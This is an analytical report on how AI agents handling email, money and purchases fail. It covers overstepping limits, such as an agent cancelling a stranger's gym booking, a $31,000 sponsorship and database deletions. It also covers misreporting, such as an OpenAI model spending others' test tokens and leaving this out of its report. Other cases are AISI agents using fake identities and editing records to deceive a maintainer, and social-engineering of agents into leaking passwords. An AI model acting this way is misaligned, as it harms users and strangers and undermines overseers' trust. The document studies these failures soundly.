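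Shapira and colleagues ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, and they gave the agents unusually free control of their machines. None of the cases involved a payment. The researchers also didn't record every failed attempt, because they were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Their results therefore don't measure how often a stranger would succeed against someone's shopping agent. But several of the failures, such as Jarvis sending the whole email, required only the ability to read an inbox and reply, which many people would happily give an assistant.

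### The stranger called George

In a similar experiment, the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an OpenClaw agent called Cass, gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and let it run for about two weeks, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026). Cass did some damage with no stranger involved. It failed to buy 50 paperclips while running up more than $100 in AI usage costs, and it signed Fry's real name to a letter to her member of Parliament that nobody had asked it to write.

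The team then added "George", who was Fry using another phone number, to a WhatsApp group and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass handed over passwords, usernames and the keys it used to connect to other services, then posted them on a public website. Fry concluded that once an agent has your passwords and bank details, "all it takes is someone who knows what to say."

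George's message combined urgency with a plausible technical reason, much like the one that got Ash to hand over emails. That is enough to explain why Cass leaked the data, without the survival instinct implied by "to save itself" in the article's headline. In the kindergarten experiments, children whose parents or teachers had taught them about strangers refused more often, but Cass gave George everything even though its owners had warned it about him by name.

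This was one staged conversation, set up by people who knew exactly how the agent worked, and Fry was making a video about it. It shows that a typed warning can fail, but not how often. Maginnis blamed the same combination as Willison: private data, internet access and instructions from people the agent shouldn't trust. Cass couldn't have told George the passwords if it had never held them in a form it could read.

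### Lobstar Wilde and the $450,000 gift

Another OpenClaw agent appears to have lost far more money to a sob story. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a developer who writes as pashpashpash describes giving his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to do whatever it liked. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens for people who begged for money online, then publicly mocking them.

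Then the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The developer had to start a new session, and the agent rebuilt its habits by reading old conversations. But it did not relearn that it already owned 52 million tokens, which nobody had written down in a file.

Soon afterwards a stranger asked for four units of the cryptocurrency Solana, about $320, saying his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent bought around $300 worth of its tokens to send him. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent him everything. The developer put the value at roughly $450,000.

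He first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that there hadn't been one. The stranger's story explains only a gift of about $300, less than 0.1% of the loss. The rest came from the crash and the misread balance. The plea set off the transfer, but the agent was already giving tokens to people who begged, with its owner's approval, so it would probably have made the same mistake with the next person who asked.

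The $450,000 figure also needs some caution. It was the market value of tokens the agent had received free, and selling 5% of the supply at once would probably have pushed the price down. The story comes from the agent's owner, and the publicity increased trading, which paid fees into the agent's wallet. He says the wallet ended that day with over $300,000, six times what he had put in.

The incident is therefore poor evidence that strangers can persuade agents to give away large sums. It is better evidence that an owner can misjudge the maximum loss. The developer had put in $50,000 and could reasonably think of that as his limit, but strangers had raised the possible loss ninefold with a gift to the agent. An owner who wants a firm limit has to cap what can leave the account, because other people may add to what is in it.

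### What one chance in a hundred becomes

Some attackers are after money. MacCleery (2026) reports in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* that when Moltbook, the forum for agents, opened in January 2026, security researchers found about 500 posts with hidden instructions meant to make agents transfer funds. Some of the instructions were meant to stay in an agent's memory and take effect later. MacCleery writes that people lost money, but she also describes ordinary crypto scams and malicious add-ons on the site, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was due to prompt injection. There were also fewer potential victims than the 1.5 million registered agents suggested, since a review traced those agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

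A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In *Agents of Chaos*, the disguised instructions failed more than 14 times in a row, but even if each attempt had a 10% chance of working, 14 straight failures would happen about 23% of the time. The rewritten constitution worked about half the time at first and every time in the end. Shapira and colleagues also cite an experiment in which prompt injection trapped agents in endless loops in over 80% of cases, though this is a different kind of harm from a stolen password.

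Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding each time. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

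The top row is for a filter that stops 95% of attacks. Willison says sellers of protective software like to quote figures like this, but he calls it a failing grade in web security. The bottom row shows that making a model ten times harder to fool helps, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by trying ten times as often, and sending another email costs almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. A model that rejects a message once will probably reject an identical copy, so 100 copies are much less likely to succeed than 100 different tries. A company that notices 50 strange messages from the same sender can also block any more. But an attacker who learns from each refusal, as the tester did with the constitution, can succeed more often than the table suggests.

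For an individual user, how often the agent encounters hostile text matters just as much. If one web page in 1,000 contained an attack and 1% of attacks worked (figures chosen only for illustration), an agent that read 50 pages a day would fall for an attack about once every five and a half years. If 2.5 million people used such an agent every day, roughly Meta's figure for Muse, about 1,250 attacks would succeed daily. A user could reasonably accept that risk for a $40 card, but the total would be a serious problem for the company running the agent.

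### Better models and gullible people

Supporters of more freedom for agents can answer that models are getting better at resisting these attacks, and that people fall for fraud too. Both points have some merit. Agents in February 2026 already refused encoded instructions that many adults wouldn't have recognized as a trick. If Patel is right that a new model appears every three or four months, the models in *Agents of Chaos* have been overtaken several times, and their failures are weak evidence of the exact success rate of attacks today. But attackers also revise their methods, so a low success rate for last year's tricks can be misleading.

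People are fooled too, and companies train their staff to spot fraudulent emails because so many employees fall for them. An owner who would have believed George might be no worse off letting an equally gullible agent handle the inbox. But the agent may read far more messages from strangers than its owner did, which would give it more chances to be fooled.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give adults and agents the same inbox, the same errands and the same fraudulent messages hidden among genuine ones. Attackers would need the same number of attempts against each, and be allowed to reword a message after a refusal. Researchers would also have to count the genuine requests each group wrongly rejected, because an agent that refused everything would avoid fraud but be useless. They should weigh failures by the money lost, since ten wasted $5 purchases matter less than one emptied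 savings account. They would have to repeat the test whenever a new model came out.

Without a test like this, nobody can say whether an agent is easier to fool than a six-year-old or harder to fool than its adult owner. The evidence about strangers therefore only partly supports the second premise of the argument from children, that agents are at least as weak as children. But strangers can persuade agents, and repeated attempts may succeed where a single one fails. That is reason enough to keep an agent that reads strangers' messages away from a savings account, even if it turns out to judge those messages better than most people do.

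## Whether agents keep within what they were allowed to do

An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this danger "agentic overreach". Such overreach occurs when an agent, in pursuing its task, does something the user did not authorize. The argument from children assumes that agents overstep limits at least as readily as children do.

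Overreach differs from an ordinary mistake. An agent that orders a bad printer for $140 has done its job poorly but kept to its $150 limit. Lobstar Wilde misread its balance when it gave away its tokens, but it didn't overstep any limits, because its owner had set none. A more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes, but it may also be better at getting around limits.

### Three ways to exceed a permission

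Sometimes an agent reads a vague instruction too broadly. Asked for a printer under $150, it might open a store credit account in the user's name to get the new-cardholder discount. An agent may also forget or ignore a stated limit, for example by ordering a $180 printer after reading 40 pages of reviews. Or it may notice the limit but decide that the user won't mind paying $165 for a printer that comes with ink.

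Clearer instructions help most with the store credit account. They help less with the $180 printer, since the instruction was already clear, and least with the $165 printer, because the agent considered the limit and decided it didn't apply. Real cases are harder to classify because outsiders seldom know exactly what the user typed.

### A meeting in Davos and a place in a gym class

A user asked an AI agent to help get a meeting at Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets. The agent found the right people, wrote to them, negotiated, and agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking the user, according to CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means*, which relays a New York Times story. Other reports put the price at $30,000 or 24,000 Swiss francs. The reports probably describe the same sum, since 24,000 francs is about $31,000 at the exchange rate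 in Swissinfo's *The price of having a say on AI in Davos* (775,000 francs to $1 million).

A request for help with a meeting doesn't set a price, and companies do pay for access at events like this, so the agent's decision wasn't absurd. But few people would expect an assistant to commit them to $31,000 without asking first. The agent seems to have done this just by exchanging messages, so a limit on the user's card would not have stopped it from agreeing, although it might have stopped the payment. CommBox, which sells AI for customer service and has an interest in the lesson readers draw from this story, doesn't say whether the user ever paid.

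The gym case involved no money but affected a stranger. Andrew, a man in Melbourne, found booking gym classes a chore and gave the job to an OpenClaw agent. Willison (2026) identifies its model as Claude Opus 4.6, which also ran Doug and Mira in *Agents of Chaos*. The agent soon reported that it could book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

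Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* recounts how the agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it told Andrew, adding that he was now third. When Andrew asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't. It apologized and promised to leave other people's places alone. Andrew then had it report the flaw to the software's provider.

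Andrew had asked a question, and the agent answered it by experimenting on a real person's booking. It learned that the change was permanent only after making it, and Andrew still didn't have a place in the class. Nobody had told the agent not to cancel other people's bookings, presumably because nobody thought it necessary. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives talks about "AI genies", which grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he notes that he used to present this sort of example as a hypothetical.

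A commentary in SC Media partly blames the gym's software for the failure, since a check on the server would have blocked the cancellation whatever the agent tried. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, relayed the press report in a notice (ASD, 2026) and warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective.

The story rests on what Andrew told and showed ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* qualifies its account with "allegedly". Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Such a company might welcome attention for what agents can do, though a story about an agent that harms a stranger and can't repair the damage would be an odd way to promote them. The case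 is better treated as a plausible report than as an established fact.

### Limits that agents lost or broke

Summer Yue later said her agent had lost her instruction to confirm before acting because her real inbox was too big, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountants' professional body. She blamed her own "rookie mistake".

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software around the model usually shortens or drops the older parts, which include instructions typed at the start. If this is what happened, the agent kept clearing Yue's inbox after losing the condition she had set, rather than defying her. The risk grows with the length of the task, so a short trial can make a typed limit look more dependable than it is.

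PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, appears to be the firm in Ben Hanson's Black Hat account of a database deleted in nine seconds. ICAEW reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude, and that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring it but could do nothing. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

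The agent's confession doesn't prove that it knew the rule and broke it. A model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in front of it, and an angry question about a deleted database makes a confession a likely continuation. The rule it quoted also concerns Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so read literally it may not have covered deleting PocketOS's database. Any programmer would have understood that the rule applied in spirit, so the case falls between a broken limit and a badly drafted one.

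Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, had a similar loss in late 2025 while using Google's Antigravity, a tool that lets agents write and run code, to sort his files. It reportedly deleted everything on the drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much. ICAEW doesn't report that he had set any limit on deleting, but a person asked to sort files would know not to delete them all.

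### The borrowed cryptocurrency

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family considered whether it was allowed to do something, and then did it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts the case from OpenAI's report. During a training task, the model had to put a program on Sepolia, a network where developers test cryptocurrency software with tokens that have no monetary value. It needed some of these tokens, but the services that normally give them away didn't supply any.

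The model searched for accounts that it could open with publicly known keys. It got a list of 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens. Its working notes included the question of whether using them would be ethical, followed by the answer that funds in such an account were "effectively abandoned" and that the tokens had no value anyway. The model spent the tokens and completed the task, but its final report did not include where they had come from.

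The model was roughly right about the harm, since nobody lost anything of value and the key was already public. But the account's holder had not given it permission, and OpenAI objected that it had substituted its own estimate of the harm for that permission. A teenager who takes $20 from a drawer that nobody opens reasons in much the same way. The argument that the account was abandoned would also apply to an old savings account with real money in it. It is unclear whether the model would have accepted the argument there, since it also gave the tokens' worthlessness as a reason in its notes.

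Leaving the source of the tokens out of the final report may matter more than spending them. OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, three months after it happened. The model may have concealed the source or merely judged it irrelevant, and the report doesn't show which. Someone who read only the report would have concluded that the task had gone well. The network's record of the transaction, which the model can't edit, would have shown whose tokens were spent.

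### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the most fully documented case by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents solve security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. The table gives AISI's counts. The figures for the five other models, and the number of runs for Mythos 5 in the third column, are calculated from those counts by subtraction.

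| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. The actions began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed strange network traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

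Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its runs (21%), but those runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each run had a 5% chance of going out of scope, all 44 would stay in scope about 10% of the time.

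AISI had made overreach easier. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

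The overall figure, 10 runs in 122, therefore doesn't show how often a shopping agent will overreach. AISI gave its agents a hacking task and tested the models in a form that companies don't sell. The runs do establish that a model can try to deceive a stranger to finish a task when nobody has told it to deceive anyone. The faulty prompts explain only part of this, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

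AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. If the agents believed the whole situation was fictional, their conduct is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive, though the effect on the maintainer, a real person, would be the same.

Some of AISI's conditions also exist outside the laboratory. Consumer agents have internet access because they need it to be useful. The filters that AISI removed are meant to stop cyberattacks, so they probably wouldn't block a $31,000 sponsorship. Agents also often get tasks that they can't complete by permitted means. Andrew's class was full, the research model couldn't get free tokens, and AISI's faulty prompts made the challenge look unsolvable. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. A few cases can't prove this, but an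 owner who asks an agent to get something that is sold out has reason to tell it that "I couldn't get it" is an acceptable answer.

### Does training reward overreach?

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to act. They have it attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score depends only on whether the model finished the task, breaking an unwritten rule doesn't lower it.

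Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attempts a hard task 100 times, succeeding 10 times within the rules and 20 times by breaking them. If training rewards every success, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts broke the rules. On an easy task, where the model succeeds 90 times within the rules and twice by breaking them, the share is about 2%. This would explain why models overreach more on hard tasks, and why the habit might persist in a model that behaves well most of the time.

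Developers can deduct points only for the breaches they detect. If they catch half of the 20 breaches on the hard task, the other 10 still get full marks, just like the 10 honest successes. Training could then favor breaches that are hard to notice. A final report that leaves out where the money came from is consistent with such training, but also with careless summarizing.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the behavior to an old problem in machine learning. She explains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that systems have long found "reward hacks", shortcuts that technically achieve the goal but violate the designers' intentions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, says similar behavior has appeared at several developers, which still can't get rid of it despite "multibillion-dollar incentives"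 to do so.

This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. The large developers train on similar text with similar methods, so a fault their models share could have any of several causes. For example, models could learn the fault from human writing, in which people cut corners and make excuses for it. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalize only one of them for unauthorized steps, and then compare the two on new tasks. Hobbhahn himself thinks the science is too immature to show whether the behavior is inevitable.

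Rewards for finishing also explain some of the cases poorly. Yue's agent lost an instruction because there was too much text, which could happen even with perfectly designed training. The explanation fits the research model best, because that model was doing a training task and kept going after the permitted route had failed.

### What the headlines leave out

Mitchell thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the decisions people made. People built AISI's agents to find weaknesses in software and then put them in a permissive environment. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

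Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents escaped containment on their own before the Hugging Face breach, which shows that agents exceeding their limits can reach real systems. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these incidents. Lists of agents behaving badly mix different failures together even more. ICAEW's list includes a McDonald's drive-through system that became known for orders such as ice cream with bacon, but that system was making mistakes, not exceeding what it was allowed to do.

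Amazon made a similar defense of its coding agent, Kiro, after the Financial Times reported that the agent had disrupted a system for tracking cloud costs for 13 hours in December 2025, when an engineer let it try to fix a problem by itself. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set permissions, and argued that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same trouble. That may well be true, but an overly broad permission does damage only when used, and an agent that tries many routes is more likely to use it than an employee who keeps to a familiar one.

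Loose set-ups account for much of what went wrong, but they are also common. James Wilson of the security show Risky Business told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on their own devices without first isolating it from everything else. In a survey by the firm Monte Carlo, which ICAEW cites, 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organizations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Even experts at AISI can misjudge how much freedom to give an agent, so people who use one for everyday tasks, such as booking a gym class, can too.

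The stronger reply is that newspapers report incidents but not uneventful errands. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gave it one task and one task in 100,000 ended in overreach, there would be 25 cases a day, or about 9,000 a year. Newspapers would report a few of them, and would probably still report a few if the rate were ten times higher or lower, so a run of alarming stories is almost no help in estimating the rate. The cases in this section show that agents overstep limits, but not that they do so more often than children, or than adults running errands for someone else.

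An owner's experience is only slightly better evidence. If an agent overreached in 1% of tasks, the chance of 300 tasks in a row without overreach would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So an owner who has seen 300 tasks go well can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the owner would need to see about 30,000 tasks go well, which would take 27 years at three a day. Both estimates assume that future tasks resemble past ones.

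A company with millions of users could collect 30,000 tasks in less than an hour. But to count how many involved an agent overreaching, it would have to compare what each user allowed with a record of what the agent did, not just with the agent's own summary.

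## Whether agents judge value and price well

Suppose an agent with a $150 limit pays $140 for a printer that another shop sells for $90. This is a bad purchase, but someone reading a log of its actions would find nothing wrong, because the agent kept to its limit and no stranger interfered. The argument from children assumes that agents misjudge what things are worth at least as badly as children do. The evidence comes partly from agents that traded real goods and partly from mock stores, where researchers can repeat the same choice thousands of times.

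### The shop in the office refrigerator

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius.

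A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

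An employee also asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently follow the argument but couldn't stick to the conclusion, perhaps because it had to rely on notes about the shop's history.

*Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius did better in the second phase, after moving to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had largely stopped having loss-making weeks by December 2025. Its inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but it was among the most effective changes. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%,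 but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. This matters to an ordinary owner, who can tell an agent to check the cost first but depends on the developer for a better model.

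Some mistakes remained. Claudius and its boss were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few adults would have known about that law either. More worryingly, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Throughout, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers so that a person would check each purchase, which means the better results are evidence about a supervised agent.

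### A shop with a three-year lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco store managed by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna hired two employees but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

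One employee said that Luna kept ordering candles, in every size and scent. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff restroom, then put them on sale in the shop, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing a New York Times report. The store's first results showed a loss of about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even (both figures are from Bloomberg, via bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*). In September a visitor from SFGate found no customers, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

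Luna isn't to blame for all of this. Rent alone is about $250 a day, and the founders told Business Insider they didn't expect the store to be lucrative. Nobody ran the same store under a human manager for comparison. PYMNTS reported that business "boomed" at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent (*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026), but that was after two weeks, when many customers may have come out of curiosity. The candles are better evidence of poor judgment than the losses, because Luna could see what was already in stock, or at least could have asked.

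Simulations allow fairer comparisons, since every model can face the same conditions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a simulated year. IntuitionLabs reports in an overview updated in September 2026 that some models now build up substantial net worth. But many of Claudius's troubles came from customers who haggled, joked and made things up, and Anthropic warns that simulations "only get you so far".

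### Sixty-nine people and a duplicate snowboard

For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend and bargained with the others on Slack, without consulting its owner again. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

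Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the two models were equally good.

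| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost buyers roughly 12%. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

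Anthropic says the people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. It asked participants to rank the results of all four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time if people had no preference. But 28 people are too few to rule out a preference. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as 17 of these 28 did, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in six. Still, the difference wasn't obvious even to people who could compare the results side by side, and an ordinary user sees only one result.

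Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Claudius improved after it had to check costs. Together, these results suggest that owners gain more by telling an agent what information to find than by telling it how to negotiate.

One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second identical snowboard was worth much less to him than the first, and the agent evidently hadn't learned from the short interview that he had one.

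Nobody tested how well the employees would have bargained for themselves. They might have got better prices, but many would probably never have bothered to sell a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Even a weak agent can be worth using for small purchases. If it overpays by $2.45 but saves its owner ten minutes, the owner comes out ahead as long as that time is worth more than $14.70 an hour.

### The top row and the first offer

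In a mock store, researchers can change a product's position or price while keeping everything else the same. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed agents pages with eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, randomly varied prices, ratings and badges, and recorded nearly 4,000 choices for each of three models.

In separate tests, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the difference was only 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25% of the time. GPT-4.1, a newer model, failed to choose a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. Each mistake costs very little, but a person who knew the products were identical would hardly ever make it.

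Position matters much more. Allouah and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each product a score, with higher scores making a purchase more likely. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, while multiplying the price by *k* subtracts 1.623 × ln *k*. The top row therefore offsets a price increase when ln *k* = 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754, or *k* is about 2.1. The agent would be as likely to buy a $149 printer from the top row as the same printer for $70 from the bottom row. Both printers would be within the user's $150 limit, and an approval request wouldn't show the cheaper one. For GPT-4.1, the top row offsets a price 1.9 times as high, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 1.2 times. The researchers probably didn't test price changes as large as a doubling, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

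Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. When they were also told to prioritize price, they became much more sensitive to it, but still showed some preference for options at the top. A user who cares about price should therefore say so, even if it seems obvious.

Agents that negotiate with sellers tend to take whichever offer arrives first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, where agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors. Depending on the model, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. The customer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good, but an agent can't check that without waiting for the others. Oddly, GPT-4.1 and other leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results in this market, so the effect of a product's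 position seems to depend on how the page presents the product.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from, so they made little use of their speed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches, which suggests that they were mainly weak at searching rather than at comparing a few good options.

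*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with people. Agents running on 17 models chose between two products in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs. Among the people, the chance of choosing a product changed by 4 percentage points when they saw it first, 5 when it had a higher rating, 9.4 when it had a lower price, and 9.9 when it carried a line such as "This product is a best seller!" Among the agents, the largest of these effects exceeded 90 points.

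Some of these large effects, which Cherep and colleagues treat as bias, may be good judgment. A shopper who always takes the cheaper of two equally rated staplers shows a very large price effect and is behaving sensibly. Some of the added lines also describe real benefits, such as free shipping. An agent is harder to defend when its choice depends on which product it saw first or on an unsupported claim about sales.

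Sellers can exploit such habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, with instructions not to invent features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. On average, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Human shoppers also respond to good copy, but a seller can test a description on the same agent hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a person.

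### Whose agent is it?

The agents discussed so far were at least trying to get their users a good deal, but a shopping agent supplied by a retailer may not be. Customers who use Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, reportedly have baskets almost 40% larger than those of other customers. This could mean that Sparky persuades people to buy more, or that people use it when they already have a lot to buy.

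Suppose, with invented numbers, that a big weekly shop costs $100 and a quick top-up costs $50. If 80% of Sparky users' trips are big shops, their average basket is $90. If only 30% of other customers' trips are, their average is $65. Sparky users' baskets are then 38% larger, even though Sparky hasn't changed any purchases. To separate the two explanations, Walmart could offer Sparky to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves spend. Even if Sparky does raise spending, that wouldn't prove harm, because some customers might be buying things they would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

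There is better evidence that a shopping assistant can steer people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which the researchers picked the sponsored e-books at random. People chose sponsored books substantially more often when an assistant actively promoted them in conversation than when a search page gave them a good position. The researchers also measured how much people valued their book, using a choice between keeping it and getting $1, and found no significant drop. The assistant therefore changed which seller got the sale without clearly leaving the customer worse off, although the measure is crude.

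*Selective Elicitation* examines a subtler method, in which an assistant steers a buyer by choosing which questions to ask. An assistant that asks about a printer's speed and photo quality but never about the cost of ink may lead the buyer to a different printer without saying anything false. So far this possibility has been tested only on simulated shoppers.

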